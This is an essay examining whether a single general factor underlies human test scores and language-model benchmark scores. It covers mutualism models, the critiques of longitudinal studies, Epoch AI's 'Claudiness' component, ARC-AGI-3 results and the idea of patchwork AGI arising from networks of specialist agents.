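Psychologists have debated whether people have one general mental ability since 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between different human tests at 0.45 to 0.50 and say a single general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's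 scores.

The second figure largely follows from the first. The usual method looks for the weighted sum of the scores, called the first principal component, that captures as much of the variation as possible. If there are $k$ tests and every pair correlates at $r$, its share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}.$$

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component, often treated as the general factor, explains 55% of the variance. A large general factor is therefore mostly another way of saying that the tests correlate.

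Spearman thought scores on different mental tests correlated because one underlying ability, a kind of mental energy, affected them all. This may be right, but the correlations can't prove it. Readings from a set of thermometers rise and fall together because the temperature causes them all. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) points out that an economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but doesn't cause any of them.

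In 1916, Godfrey Thomson described how test scores could correlate without a general ability. If the mind contains 100 small, independent processes and each test uses 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25. If each score is the sum of the processes used, the two tests will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to what psychologists find. Critics reply that some very narrow tests are strongly related to the general factor, although on Thomson's account they should use few processes.

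### Abilities that help one another grow

Another explanation, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, is that separate abilities improve one another as a child develops. A child who knows more words can follow more complicated explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. They called this mutualism and adapted an equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other:

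$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j x_i}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is how fast it grows, $K_i$ is the limit it would reach without help, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. The first part describes growth that slows as the ability approaches its limit. The second part adds the help from other abilities. Once growth stops, the left side is zero, and the equation simplifies to

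$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j.$$

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a share of all the others.

Take two abilities that help each other equally, with $M = 0.5$. Solving the two equations together gives

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + 0.5K_2}{0.75}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + 0.5K_1}{0.75}.$$

Someone whose limits are both 6 reaches 12 in each ability. Someone whose first limit is 10 and whose second is 6 reaches about 17.3 in the first ability and 14.7 in the second. The second person has a higher limit in only one ability but ends up better at both.

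Now suppose that across a population the two limits are independent and vary equally, so knowing one gives no information about the other. The grown abilities still correlate, because each contains part of the other's limit. Their correlation is

$$\frac{2M}{1 + M^2} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8,$$

although there is no common cause. Much weaker help is enough if there are more abilities. With ten that all help one another equally, $M$ only has to be about 0.075 for every pair to correlate at 0.5.

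In the full model, each limit depends partly on genes and partly on the environment. Even if every limit were inborn, the general factor might not appear until the abilities grew. Evidence that genes affect intelligence therefore wouldn't show that people are born with one general ability.

### Following people over time

To tell whether people have one general ability, researchers have to watch their abilities develop, because testing them once can't settle the question. Van der Maas and colleagues show that a mutualism model in which all abilities help each other equally predicts exactly the same correlations as a model with one general factor.

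Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and reasoning (completing visual patterns), then retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. People with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model, in which each ability helps the other grow, fitted the results better than a model in which a general ability drove both or one in which only reasoning helped vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. The effects were stronger than in the older group, as Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues had predicted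 for an age when abilities grow faster.

However, the pattern could be a statistical artifact. Suppose two teenagers get the same score on a reasoning test, but one knows far more words. Because vocabulary and reasoning correlate, she is probably the better reasoner and scored below her ability. She will probably do better next time even if neither of them learns anything.

The 2017 analysis compared people with equal starting scores in this way. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data without making the starting scores equal in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, and found that neither ability had much effect on gains in the other. They also ran the analysis backward in time, which should have reversed the sign of a real benefit. The estimates stayed positive, though they were too small to be statistically significant. The 2019 study corrected for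 unreliable test questions, which helps with part of this problem but not with day-to-day variation in people's performance.

Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, make a similar objection to a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren. They didn't have the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to it. Only the model used in the original study suggested that associative learning and fluid intelligence helped each other grow.

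The mutualism model shows that a general factor doesn't require a general ability, but there is little firm evidence that human abilities develop this way. Researchers could get stronger evidence by teaching extra vocabulary to a random half of a group of children and checking whether their reasoning improved more than the other half's. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that such transfer between abilities is often weak and limited to related ones, though their model requires only weak transfer.

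### One factor in the scores of language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard test, as a mental test. In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that three factors best explained the scores: one involving understanding a text, one predicting the next word, and one reasoning. They concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic". But they had only slightly more models than tests, their statistical model fitted poorly, and the factors correlated with one another.

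Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near copies, which left 591. Scores on different tests correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the usual figure for people, and one general factor accounted for most of the variation.

Analyses from 2026 agree that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses benchmarks that developers commonly report. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his main tests.

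| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but it also finds evidence for up to three factors.

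The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a possible weakening of the general factor. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began releasing models that reason at length. The second figure comes from four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change.

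He also removed the general component from the scores on his five main tests and found that the remainders mostly correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities underneath the general one. But all five tests had nearly equal weight in that component, so each model's remainders add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, almost exactly what he found. The few pairs that stayed positive, such as advanced mathematics and advanced science, are better evidence of specialisation.

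### What the factor measures

The general factor might mostly measure how large a model is. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, which is known to predict performance. When he built a statistical model that treats size separately, the dominant factor disappeared. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of weights in a model and its general score. In a simple linear analysis, size alone would therefore account for about 29% of the differences in general scores (0.54 squared). Models of the same size must also differ in something that affects many tests.

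Network size and general ability may not be competing explanations. If a larger network is better at everything because it can learn more complicated patterns, that seems a lot like a general ability. But it could also be better because it has room for more separate skills.

Including both old and new models also makes any two tests correlate, because models from 2019 do badly at almost everything and recent ones do well at almost everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, his general component still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%, so progress over the years explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

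Models also learn from much of the same text. If a model's developers collected more of the internet, or filtered it better, the model might improve in law, history and chemistry at once, even if no single ability underlies all three. Removing the time trend doesn't rule this out, because models released in the same month can have very different training data.

Finally, the tests may be too similar. Nine of the twelve in Ilić and Gignac's analysis came from one collection of exam questions, and three of those nine used questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Scores in European and American history correlated at 0.97. None of the twelve tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this probably inflated their factor, but they point out that the verbal parts of human intelligence tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Test length may explain some of the remaining gap, because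 a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes its scores more reliable than a person's.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to work out what its index of general capability measures. The index combines 39 benchmarks into one number, which predicts the individual scores quite well. Epoch AI also found that the rankings of models on any two benchmarks typically had a correlation of 0.73, and that the correlation was nearly as high between different kinds of test as between similar ones.

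According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variation in models' benchmark scores, and every benchmark contributes to it positively. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it separates models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

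Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability affects performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want models that do many things and developers pay to improve all of them.

Benchmark scores would look similar whether systems learned one general ability or many separate ones. Suppose three developers spend $1 million, $2 million and $3 million respectively on each of ten unrelated abilities, and every ability improves in proportion to the money. Scores on the ten abilities will correlate perfectly across the three systems, even though none of the abilities helps any other.

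Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't automatically become exceptional at mathematics. But these Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may not show the same pattern. If later models are strong at mathematics too, we would need to know how much mathematical training Anthropic had added before counting this as evidence for the deep view.

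Experiments on training are more informative than correlations here. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere pretrained models with and without computer code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, so training in one area helped in another. But training can also involve trade-offs. Among the models Burnell and colleagues studied, those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text. This is only a correlation, but it's what one would expect if developers can improve one ability at the expense of another.

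Language models probably fall somewhere between the two worlds. Some learning transfers, as mutualism requires, but if it transferred freely, developers wouldn't need to build so many specialised training tasks.

### A general factor and uneven ability

A strong general factor can exist even though these systems are much better at some things than others. GPT-5, for example, received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Factor analysis compares models with one another and doesn't measure whether one model is equally good at different things.

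Factor analysis can miss abilities that every model lacks. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 in algebra and 2, 4 and 6 at reading clocks. The two tests correlate perfectly, so a factor analysis would find a single general factor, even though the best model does very well at algebra and very poorly at reading clocks. If all three scored zero on clocks, the analysis would have to exclude that test, because a correlation can't be calculated unless scores differ. Memory storage would have been excluded for GPT-4 and GPT-5 for this reason, since both scored zero.

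Epoch AI suggests looking for a new benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether results on it follow the general factor. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is fairly close to such a benchmark. The foundation's cofounder François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The test consists of small games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and scores higher for using fewer actions.

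People can solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. These models were doing very well on many other benchmarks, so their general ability didn't extend to this one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one official setup and 99.9% on another.

The rise could mean that general ability had improved enough to cover such games, or that developers had trained their models on similar ones. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the companies don't publish their training data. The difference between Astra's two scores is easier to interpret, since both came from the same model on the same day.

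### The model and its surroundings

The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the lower score comes from its standard setup, which treats every company's model alike. The higher score comes from a setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, which grows during a long game until only parts of it can be kept. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models.

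Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the better measure of Astra depends on what counts as part of the system. The lower figure is probably the better measure of what the network itself can do, though even the standard setup gives it some help. The higher figure better reflects what a customer can get done, if the customer gets the same features. People also do long calculations much better with pencil and paper, even though the knowledge of arithmetic is their own.

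The kind of help matters more than the amount. A feature that keeps useful notes in any long task is like the paper. A program that listed the games' likely goals would be more like the king safety rules that people once wrote for Stockfish, and would supply some of the knowledge that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

Testing several models with and without the same features would help to separate the model's contribution from that of the features. If weak models also rose to nearly 100%, most of the improvement would come from the features. If only strong models improved, a better explanation would be that the standard setup had prevented them from using an ability they already had. Both mattered in AlphaGo Zero, whose network was far weaker without the search, but the search needed the network to suggest good moves.

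### A network with no general member

If a model's abilities depend on its surroundings, those surroundings could include other models. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. They call this "patchwork AGI".

Their argument starts from the unevenness of current systems. Agents differ in their skills and tools, so together they can do work that none could do alone. To write a report on a company, for example, one agent could search for its accounts, another extract the figures, a third write code to analyse them, and a fourth assign the work and combine the results.

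Tomašev and colleagues also expect economic pressure toward networks of specialist agents. The most capable model is expensive to use for simple work, so customers have a reason to use cheaper specialists where they can. As more specialists become available, agents that find the right one and pass work to it become more useful. Shared technical standards already let agents from different companies communicate. If Tomašev and colleagues are right, the network could become general without anyone deciding to build a general system, and safety tests on each agent separately might miss this.

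The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on reasoning rather than evidence. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams of agents did much better than a single agent at financial analysis but much worse at planning in a game. In any case, the members of those teams were general-purpose language models. The same problem arises with the agents that Evans and colleagues describe, which copy themselves, give the copies parts of a task and combine the results. The copies can divide the work, but they all have the same abilities.

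Research on human groups has a similar limitation. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups of two to five people various tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on others. A single factor explained over 40% of the differences between groups and was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence. Later researchers have disputed how distinct this factor is from individual ability. Even if it is distinct, these groups can't show that general ability can arise from members who lack it, because every member could already talk, plan and learn.

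Passing work to the right specialist is also hard. Suppose each specialist succeeds at 90% of the tasks in its own field and none outside it, and the network chooses the right specialist 95% of the time. The network will then succeed at 85.5% of single tasks. A project that needs five such tasks in a row will succeed only about 46% of the time if nobody corrects mistakes.

To choose well, an agent has to understand a problem well enough to see what kind of problem it is. An agent that could do this for any problem might count as general, in which case the network would have a general member after all. Tomašev and colleagues could reply that markets distribute work without anyone understanding all of it. A buyer can rely on prices and reputations without knowing how the seller does the job. This works best for familiar jobs, where sellers have a record.

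An unfamiliar job is harder for a network of specialists, because no member has a record of doing it. Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence as scoring well on a broad list of known tasks. A network of fixed specialists could do that, but it would do badly on Chollet's measure unless it could train new members or combine existing ones in new ways. Companies usually give a new job to someone who can learn it.
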